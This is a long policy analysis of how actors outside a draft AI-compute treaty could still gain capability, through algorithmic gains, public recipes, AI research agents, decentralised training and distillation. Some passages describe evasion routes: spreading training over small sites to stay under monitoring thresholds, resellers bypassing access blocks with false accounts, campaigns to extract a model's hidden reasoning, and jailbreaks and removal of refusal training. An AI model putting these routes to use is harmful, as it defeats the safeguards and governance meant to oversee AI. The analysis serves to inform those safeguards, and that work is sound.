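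A critic who replied to Scher suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result, since almost any successor would look efficient next to them. When Scher excluded them, the average dropped from about 60 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections remain. The separate lines range from a twofold fall a year to a 30,000-fold one, which is a bad sign for the method, and developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses much the same approach in an appendix, gets a range of 2 to 400 with a median around 10, and calls it quite unreliable. Even so, the critic agreed that 3 is too low for what Scher was measuring.

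Scher measured *catch-up*, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It is the right measure for proliferation in ordinary times, but under a ban it would be right only for capabilities reached before the ban, because beyond those there would be no leader to copy.

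Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, says the guess might change from day to day. The table shows how much depends on this figure.

| Yearly gain g | Where the figure comes from | Compute after four years for a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today | Time on 16 H100s | Years until it needs only 10^22 FLOP |
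|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research stops everywhere | 10^24 | 2 years | Never |
| 1.2 | A little research continues | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 year | 25 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 4.2 |
| 6 | Epoch AI's index | 7.7 × 10^20 | 14 hours | 2.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^20 | Under 2 hours | 2.0 |
| 20 | Scher's best guess | 6.3 × 10^18 | 7 minutes | 1.5 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 7.7 × 10^16 | 5 seconds | 1.1 |

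The last two entries in the fourth column are not credible. A few minutes' training on 16 chips in 2030 will not produce a model as good as DeepSeek-V3. The high rates describe a year or two of catching up, when imitation is easy, and Scher offers his figure of 20 only for the year ahead. The final column is more reliable because most of its entries assume that the high rates hold for less than three years. A limit of 16 chips might keep today's 10^24 capabilities out of reach for between a little over one year and about four years.

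In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites the whole range from 3 to 60 and concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. This conclusion holds even at the low end of the range if the halt is meant to last for years.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates treat g as the same for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The 2024 estimate implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient in about a decade. Gundlach's team trained small models, removed the main innovations of the period one at a time, and measured how much extra compute each model then needed. Together, the innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding generous estimates from other research for improvements the team could not test, such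 as better data, brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

They found that most of the missing gain came from developers moving, around 2017, from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which almost all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments it rose from roughly 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. With the other changes, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over ten years.

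Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small ones. A 20-fold gain in 11 years is about 1.3-fold a year (g = 1.3). At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would take 17 or 18 years, compared with about six if g is 2.1 and four if g is 3.

This offers limited reassurance, because any outside actor worth worrying about can use far more than 10^16 FLOP. One H100 can perform that much computation in ten seconds. Sixteen can reach 10^22 FLOP in a week, close to the size at which the estimated gain was 3,360-fold. So a small state, or even a well-funded group with a roomful of chips, would have benefited from most of the historical progress. Scale matters more for future progress. If the next advance comparable to the transformer helps only above 10^25 FLOP, an outsider with 100 chips will gain little from it. And as a capability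 becomes cheaper to train, further savings have to come from methods that work in smaller and smaller runs, so assuming a constant g probably overstates the later fall in costs.

The evidence is also limited. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP for transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the estimate for 10^22 extrapolates the trend by at least four orders of magnitude. The team did not test post-training or better data. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains most recent progress, and nobody has shown that its benefits depend on scale in the same way.

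Ho and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own result. They never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, and they wrote that they had no compelling evidence that anyone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one.

### Cheaper chips, cheaper answers and home computers

Better chips lower the dollar cost of training even if methods don't improve. Pilz and colleagues report that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years for the AI chips they reviewed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the yearly gain, h, at about 1.5-fold over six decades of computing. The dollar cost of a capability then falls by a factor of g × h each year. With g = 3 and h = 1.5, that factor is 4.5, or about 410 over four years. The cost in the ImageNet example fell at least 200-fold over the same length of time, so the estimate is roughly the right size.

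If a ban drove g down to 1, h alone would still cut the cost of a capability to a hundredth in a little over 11 years. An outsider would benefit only if it could buy the new chips, and the draft treaty would stop members from selling AI chips to non-members. A limit stated in H100-equivalents would stay the same as newer chips made each H100-equivalent cheaper, but breaking it would cost less.

The price of using a finished model is falling faster than the cost of training one, but people often quote it as if it were about training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Epoch AI that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. That price is what a user pays to have a finished model answer the questions, and it does not include what a newcomer would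 pay to train one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the same kind of price is falling 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes this to market forces and better hardware as well as better methods. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the part due to methods is only about 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

The price of using a model can fall because its developer spent more on training. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, so that it matches a bigger one and costs less to run. Training with 10 to 100 times more compute cuts the cost of each use by roughly a factor of ten. Users then pay less, but anyone building that model from scratch would pay more than before.

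Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could on its own run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a 2025 Epoch AI analysis that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of 5 to 22 months for downloadable models of any size. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the lag for consumer hardware at less than a year. The real lag may be somewhat longer than the benchmarks suggest, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

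*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found the same trend in the records of more than 5,000 downloadable models. The model size needed for a middling score fell about tenfold in a year. Consumer computers also improved, and people in most of the world can buy them without a licence.

Running a compact model is far easier than training one. An RTX 5090 has perhaps a fifth of an H100's training speed, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would take it more than a year and a half. Home users therefore depend on someone with many more chips to train and release each compact model. A ban might not stop this, because Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24, although inspectors would first have to approve the run. If developers could still make such models, home users might reach something like the frozen frontier within a year or two and then stay at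 that level.

### Could outsiders keep g high on their own?

The yearly gain comes from research, much of it done by companies in the United States and China. If a ban stopped their work, past values of g would be of little use for predicting future ones.

A rough calculation shows how far g might fall. Suppose efficiency depends on the total research ever done, which had been doubling every year before the ban. Without the ban, the next year's research would have equalled everything done before it. Outsiders who managed a tenth of that would add 10 per cent to the total in their first year. If each doubling had made methods 3 times as efficient, the extra 10 per cent would make them about 1.16 times as efficient. If each doubling had made them 10 times as efficient, the figure would be 1.37. At those rates, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take between 15 and 30 years. It would take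 longer if the outsiders never expanded their effort, because each year's work would be a smaller addition to the total. The one-tenth is an assumption. It might be too low if Britain, France, Japan and India all stayed out of the agreement, and much too high if the only outsiders were a few poor states.

Outsiders would also lack the means to find out which ideas work. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A group with 16 chips could not tell which methods would work at large scale. A state with 10,000 could test many ideas, but not at the scale American companies use. A ceiling on the size of training runs would limit researchers in member states in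 the same way, so a ban might slow efficiency research even without forbidding it.

Some improvements in training methods may help only actors with a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this scale dependence, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is the training compute. Better methods then don't help anyone whose T is smaller than A. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers were doing large runs. Actors limited to less than 10^24 FLOP would look for methods that work at that scale, and nobody knows how many exist.

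Data would also be an obstacle. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on it, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. An outsider could avoid some of this expense through distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. However, the best model available to copy would date from before the ban, so distillation would do little to help an outsider surpass the capabilities that existed when the ban began.

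Secrecy about AI methods hinders outsiders now but could help them later. OpenAI described the methods behind GPT-2 in detail in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that such secrecy could slow small developers substantially, but argues that they still catch up in the long run as long as the progress available to everyone does not stop entirely. When a ban began, the leading companies would also hold methods that outsiders had never used. If those methods leaked, an outsider could gain several years of progress at once. Pilz and colleagues think that the secrets of leading companies already spread mainly through employees who change jobs.

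All this suggests that g would be well below 3 for outsiders working alone, perhaps between 1.2 and 2, after an initial jump from adopting what others already knew. At those rates, a hundredfold reduction takes between 7 and 25 years. The main reason to doubt this range is that AI models could do some of the research. Barnett argues that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI could replace those researchers, and notes that a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a handful.

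## How far published training methods replace expert staff

An outsider that cannot improve on existing training methods can still copy the many that researchers have published. For some models, anyone can download the training text, code, settings and log of what went wrong. An outsider could use these to manage with fewer scientists, provided the published methods are good enough and the rest of the work does not depend on judgement nobody has written down.

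### What is public at each stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has given the fullest public account of building a language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model with 32 billion weights, and Ai2 also released the model's data, code, logs and intermediate versions.

Preparing the data means collecting text, removing duplicates and rubbish, and deciding how much of each kind to include. Ai2 released about 9 trillion fragments of cleaned text and the tools used to clean it. Most companies release nothing comparable, even when they let people download the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) graded developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about their training data, training compute and how people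 use their models.

A model's architecture, or structure, is much less secret, at least for Chinese models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, lists the number of layers, their width and the settings of the parts inside them. The larger version has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one fragment of text, a design called *mixture of experts*. People who download an open-weight model get its structure anyway.

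Ai2 published working code for pre-training as well as settings. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, so a newcomer no longer has to write its own.

Public knowledge is weakest in *reinforcement learning*, the part of post-training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at problems. Ai2 published its problems and code for this too. But Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training and left Ai2 in 2026, wrote in *Farewell Ai2* on Interconnects that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and that the gap was growing.

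Developers use evaluation to make decisions during a project as well as to grade the result. To choose between two collections of training text, they train a small model on each and compare the scores. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tests, so Ai2 built and published a set of tests that can still measure differences between them.

### What small teams have reproduced

Ettinger and colleagues trained and evaluated their 32-billion-weight model in about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the training method. The paper has more than 60 authors. A version with some extra reinforcement learning roughly matched Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model of the same size, although Ai2 used about a sixth as much text. It scored 78 per cent on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, against 71 for Qwen,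 but 58 against 67 on a test of difficult science questions. Lambert acknowledged that Ai2's models were far behind the best models, even those of similar size.

A much smaller team did nearly as well. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, trained a 32-billion-weight model in the summer of 2025. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days one engineer kept the run going while working mainly on other things. A few doctoral students gave advice, and Google supplied its AI chips, called TPUs. Before post-training, the model beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests and tied with Olmo 3 overall, though Olmo 3 was better at mathematics and programming.

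In September 2026 the same project started a larger run, using chips donated by the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of which are used for each fragment of text, to be trained on 18 trillion fragments. Pre-training was due to finish on 1 December. The team publicly predicted the final score from runs 300 times smaller.

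By the usual formula (6 × parameters × training tokens), the Olmo run took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the first Marin run 1.2 × 10^24 and the new Marin run 2.5 × 10^24. DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 for the larger V4 model. Leading companies had passed the scale of the Olmo and Marin runs by 2023, and the biggest American runs of 2025 were hundreds of times larger. A country with a few million dollars and a handful of good engineers could therefore train a respectable model from public recipes, but it could download a better one for free. These projects are weak evidence that the same country could train something near the frontier.

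Magic, a small company, has come much closer, using methods it has not published. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a model that predicts unfamiliar text and code as well as DeepSeek's V4-Pro does before post-training, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. The training run took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $500,000. The model from a run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, beat every open model Magic tested. Magic describes itself as probably the smallest team in the world training models with a trillion weights.

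A model that predicts text well is not yet a finished product. After a short course of reinforcement learning, the $500,000 model solved 31 per cent of a private set of competition mathematics problems. The finished DeepSeek model, which had presumably received far more post-training, solved 65 per cent. The $4 million model solved 72 per cent.

A leak of Magic's recipe could weaken a ban, because an outsider with 16 H100s might be able to use the recipe even though it could not have developed it. Those chips could perform the recipe's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP training run in about four months, provided that the model fitted in their memory. Developing the recipe took far more compute. The four largest runs that Magic lists, from late 2024 onwards, total about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is fifty times as much and not far short of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. That total excludes Magic's smaller experiments.

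### What the recipes leave out

Magic's methods are secret, but an employee could presumably write them down. Tacit knowledge is harder to transfer, a problem that also slowed some weapons programmes. In AI development, tacit knowledge is most useful for choosing experiments, working out why a run is failing, and keeping large numbers of chips busy.

Choosing experiments is difficult because small tests mislead. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones, and that it could remove some features that most language models have without harm. It now tests each proposed change by training three models, the largest with a hundred times the compute of the smallest, and keeps the change only if the trend suggests it will help at full scale. Its gains came from tens of such changes, whose effects multiplied. Finished recipes usually leave out the changes that failed,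 so a reader may waste months repeating those failures.

Magic's procedure also shows that some judgement can become routine, since a team with enough chips can measure a trend instead of relying on an experienced researcher's intuition. But this takes many chips, and the outsiders with the fewest experts will often have the fewest chips too.

The Marin team's training run shows what diagnosing faults involves. After about 70,000 training steps, the model's error began to jump upwards repeatedly. The engineer limited the size of the corrections, skipped suspicious steps, rebuilt part of the training state and tried a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into corrections. The jumps continued until the team switched mid-run to a slightly different architecture, with an extra step that keeps certain internal values in range. Near the end, the team found that test material had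 got into a mathematics dataset and that a flaw in the data shuffling was distorting the error. The team fixed both problems and repeated the last stage.

Any of these faults could have ruined the model if the people training it had not recognised the problem. But Marin has now published its full records, along with a tool for asking questions about them, so the next team can look up the answer. Much of what people call tacit knowledge in AI may simply be knowledge that companies have no reason to publish. Still, the Marin team says that problems inevitably appear the first time anyone trains at a larger scale, so the log of a 32-billion-weight run will not cover everything that goes wrong in a run a hundred times bigger.

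Hardware becomes a problem mainly at that larger scale. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. That is about one interruption for every 50,000 hours of chip time. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, then:

- 16 chips would suffer one interruption every four months.
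- 1,000 chips would suffer one every two days.
- 10,000 chips would suffer one every five hours, or about 550 during the 117 days that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them.

A group with a roomful of chips can restart a training run by hand after a fault, but a state with 10,000 chips needs software that detects faults, replaces the bad machine and resumes from a recent saved copy. It also needs people who can repair that software at night. Engineers must also divide the model among the chips to suit the connections between them. DeepSeek left out one common way of dividing the work for V3 because the links inside its machines were slower than usual. A state that had smuggled in an odd mixture of chips could not simply copy someone else's arrangement.

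Public documents and a few able engineers seem to be enough for a training run of around 10^24 FLOP. The documents don't cover runs of 10^26 FLOP, so an outsider would have to learn from its own mistakes, hire people who had already made them, or get the skill from AI.

### Whether AI agents can supply the missing skill

An *AI agent* is a model that works through a task over many steps, writing programs, running them and reacting to the results. Several groups now measure how well agents do machine-learning research. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can automate post-training. According to *AutoTrainess* (2026), PostTrainBench covers the whole workflow, while earlier tests covered separate experiments or the reproduction of published results.

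By October 2026, frontier agents could post-train a model from start to finish. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which they do this with public data for about $12,000 in chip time and AI usage, less than half the price of one H100 in mid-2025. Once the system had removed the practical obstacles to running experiments, the clearest remaining limit was that the agents' ideas were too similar to one another.

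That limit would hold back a company trying to advance the field much more than an outsider trying to catch up. Until the outsider has caught up with published research, it needs someone who can carry out known methods competently, and originality matters less. Agents may therefore help followers more than leaders, at least for a while.

The draft treaty's limits would do little to restrict this use of agents, because they allow up to 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Even if the whole $12,000 were spent on H100s at $2 an hour, it would buy 6,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

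*Athanor* states the condition that the user must be able to score the desired behaviour automatically. A computer can check a mathematical answer or test whether a program works, but it cannot easily check whether instructions for a physical task would succeed in a laboratory. A criminal group could therefore train a better model for breaking into computers far more easily than a terrorist group could train one for building a weapon.

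Agents also do some of the research behind pre-training. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) gave them nine tasks, each of which was to make a language model more efficient without letting its quality fall below a set level. The agents produced a broad range of ideas about architecture and software, and their progress depended on their budget and on what they could see of earlier attempts. The benchmark does not cover the whole research process or assess scientific novelty.

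Neither project asked agents to look after thousands of chips for months, or to risk tens of millions of dollars on an idea that had worked only in small models. Anthropic uses Claude to write most of its code, which suggests that agents can contribute to work at that scale, but Anthropic also has many experienced people checking the results. An outsider would rely on agents for the judgement it lacked, and might not notice when they were wrong. Adding more agents would not make tests on small models less misleading about what works in large ones.

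Agents already reduce the number of scientists an outside actor needs, probably by a lot for post-training and by less for a big pre-training run. A government that might once have had to recruit fifty specialists could perhaps manage with five and a large supply of agents, though both numbers are guesses. The five would still matter. Magic makes the same point in its recruiting pitch, claiming that one person with strong judgement has never had more impact.

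If this is right, a ban depends more on controlling access to strong agents and somewhat less on watching scientists. *Athanor* used frontier models as its agents, and most of these run on their developers' servers, so the developers can refuse customers. If a ban stopped new training but left existing agents on sale to everyone, this help would still be available.

### Training over the internet

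Published methods could also help an outsider hide its chips by spreading one training run over many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two versions of this. Large companies can link several of their own data centres, which they do for more power and capacity, and volunteers can pool chips over the internet.

Communication is the main obstacle. In the simplest form of shared training, each site holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step the sites average their corrections, so that the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre this takes a moment. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so sending and receiving a 32-bit correction for each takes

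2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The run needed about 235,000 such exchanges, which would take around 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways for training sites to communicate far less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before the sites compare results, and the model ends up only slightly worse. Sites can also shorten each message by sending only the largest corrections, rounding them off, and saving the rest for a later message. These techniques spread quickly after publication. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes how three researchers reproduced DiLoCo and scaled it to three times the original model size. They trained across three countries on two continents, kept the chips working 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and released the code.

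*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind with a full account of its results. At least 70 participants joined and left during the run, with about 17 contributing at any one time, and together they trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion fragments of text. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, slightly more computing power than the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. They repeatedly trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging corrections compressed to less than a hundredth of their normal size.

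The model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66 for Meta's model, and did slightly worse on some tests of common sense. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, half the draft treaty's ceiling. 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, but we cannot tell from the number of weights how much training that model received.

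Models can also be trained on cheaper hardware. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections. They got 63 per cent of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Each machine held only a slice of the model, so no participant needed enough memory for all of it. The run used only 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twentieth as much as the Covenant run.

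Companies have better network connections and can lose even less quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found no loss of quality in a 5-billion-weight model trained with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-weight model trained with the same method across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

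Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across many machines, because most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which each machine can do without communicating with the others. Epoch AI cites a 2025 project that used more than 800 machines to post-train a 32-billion-parameter model.

In late 2025 the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and Epoch AI calculated that they would take about five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. If a ban froze the frontier, the same growth would close a thousandfold gap in 2.3 years. But Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can assemble enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed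 about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

A single well-funded owner could buy the chips instead. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated a developer who spreads hardware over sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents each, links them at 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to two years.

| Training compute reached | Sites | Chips in total | Equivalent compute in a well-planned central run | Hardware cost |
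|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (about GPT-4) | 101 | 1,616 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The fourth column is lower than the first in the bigger runs because small sites have little memory, so the owner has to train a model too small for the amount of computation. This wastes much of the computation, and averaging the work of many sites whose results have diverged wastes more.

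At 10^25 FLOP, the hardware costs about three times as much as it would in one building, which is bearable. At 10^26, the owner would need about 75,000 chips for two years, while a single data centre could perform the same number of operations in that time with roughly 1,600. Rahman's assumptions are mostly pessimistic about larger scales, so better methods could narrow the difference. The results still suggest that evading the 16-chip limit is cheap around the draft treaty's ceiling but very expensive near today's frontier.

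A non-party state could put its chips in one building, so it would have little reason to accept these losses unless it expected someone to bomb the building. The method suits a company or government agency hiding inside a country that had signed. Much of the code is public, but the method demands more skill than ordinary training because engineers also have to cope with slow links and unreliable machines. A terrorist group could not easily recruit volunteers for a public network without attracting informers, and it would still do better to download a model.

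## Getting capability by copying, stealing or renting models

An outsider has little reason to train its own model if it can use somebody else's. It could download published weights, steal unpublished ones, pay for access, or train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. All of these cost far less than a frontier training run, but they depend on someone having already built a strong model. That limits how capable a model an outsider could get this way once the leading developers had stopped.

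### Downloading open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, put the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

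The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares open models released since May 2024 with closed ones, using one fixed version of a benchmark index. Most came out two to six months after a closed model with the same score, Gigazine reported in December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a Claude model that was only 64 days older. But an open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. By 3 December, 93 days had gone by since closed models passed that score, and Anthropic had released a stronger model.

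Tests that developers cannot prepare for show a longer lag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models on nine benchmarks, two of them private. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in breaking into computer systems in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated six to seven months in October. Six months is a reasonable middle figure.

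Anyone can download these models, but the biggest are hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a file of 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that it needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more chips. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would leave unregistered, have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total (80 gigabytes each), which is too little to hold the file. Their owner could shrink the model further or keep part of it in slower memory, but this would reduce its quality or speed.

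Smaller models are easier to run but weaker. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model scored 3 points below the leading closed model. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An outsider with little hardware is therefore more than four months behind.

Renting chips removes much of this obstacle. Kimi K3 fits in the memory of 24 H100s, which cost $48 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour. Companies also host open models and charge for each use. A long test of hacking ability cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and AISI estimated that it would cost $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

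Safeguards on released weights are unreliable. Monitoring, filters and account bans work only while the developer hosts the model. On someone else's machine, the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Some developers also do little to make their models refuse harmful requests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in their tests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that in an earlier CAISI test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

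A ban could stop the supply of strong new open models, because training them takes more compute than the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10^24. If the ban began today and covered China, outsiders would still have open models about six months behind the best closed models at that time.

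### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation could close part of that gap. The follower sends a stronger model (the teacher) a large number of questions and stores the answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to produce the same answers. For a question x and an answer made of fragments y₁, y₂, and so on, training reduces

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to each fragment of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. The follower never needs the teacher's weights. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful, because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. American companies therefore try to hide that reasoning, and distillers try to extract it.

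The training itself takes little compute. Training an existing model with 32 billion weights on 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of a teacher model's answers would take about 6 × 32 billion × 10 billion, or 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual formula. Sixteen H100s could do this in about 34 hours, and the draft treaty would not require the owner to report a cluster of that size. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories still need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. Much of that presumably goes into building a good student model and into reinforcement learning afterwards, and a follower can avoid some of it by starting from an open-weight model.

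Access to the teacher model is harder to get, since American companies block users in China and some other countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers who get around these blocks. They open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then pass on their customers' requests. Many also save the conversations and sell them, so a laboratory can buy a teacher's answers without opening an account. Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026, and that Alibaba's was the largest it had measured. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests to find ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

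The US government made similar accusations. On 22 July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of fragments of text over millions of exchanges since late 2024. They alleged that Moonshot alone had used 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

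In April China's foreign ministry called US accusations of AI technology theft "entirely baseless" (AFP, *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'*, 2026). In July the commerce ministry argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models themselves (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

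The timing argument is only partly convincing. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the American agencies' claim that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and the training can take only days. But pre-training a model of Kimi K3's size probably takes months, so Moonshot must have done much of the work without help from the newest American models.

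The accusations also have weaknesses. SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred, but did not document, that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns. Its list of the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Grok 4, but these came out more than five months after R1 first appeared, so they could have helped only with later versions. Anthropic can see its own records, but it has a commercial interest in tighter controls on Chinese rivals. It seems likely that distillation took place on a large scale, but it is less clear how much it contributed.

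### How much capability distillation transfers

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in January 2026, close to the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored five months earlier. Estimates of training compute, one of which Epoch AI labels speculative, imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much as OpenAI. Distillation could explain some of the difference, but so could better published methods.

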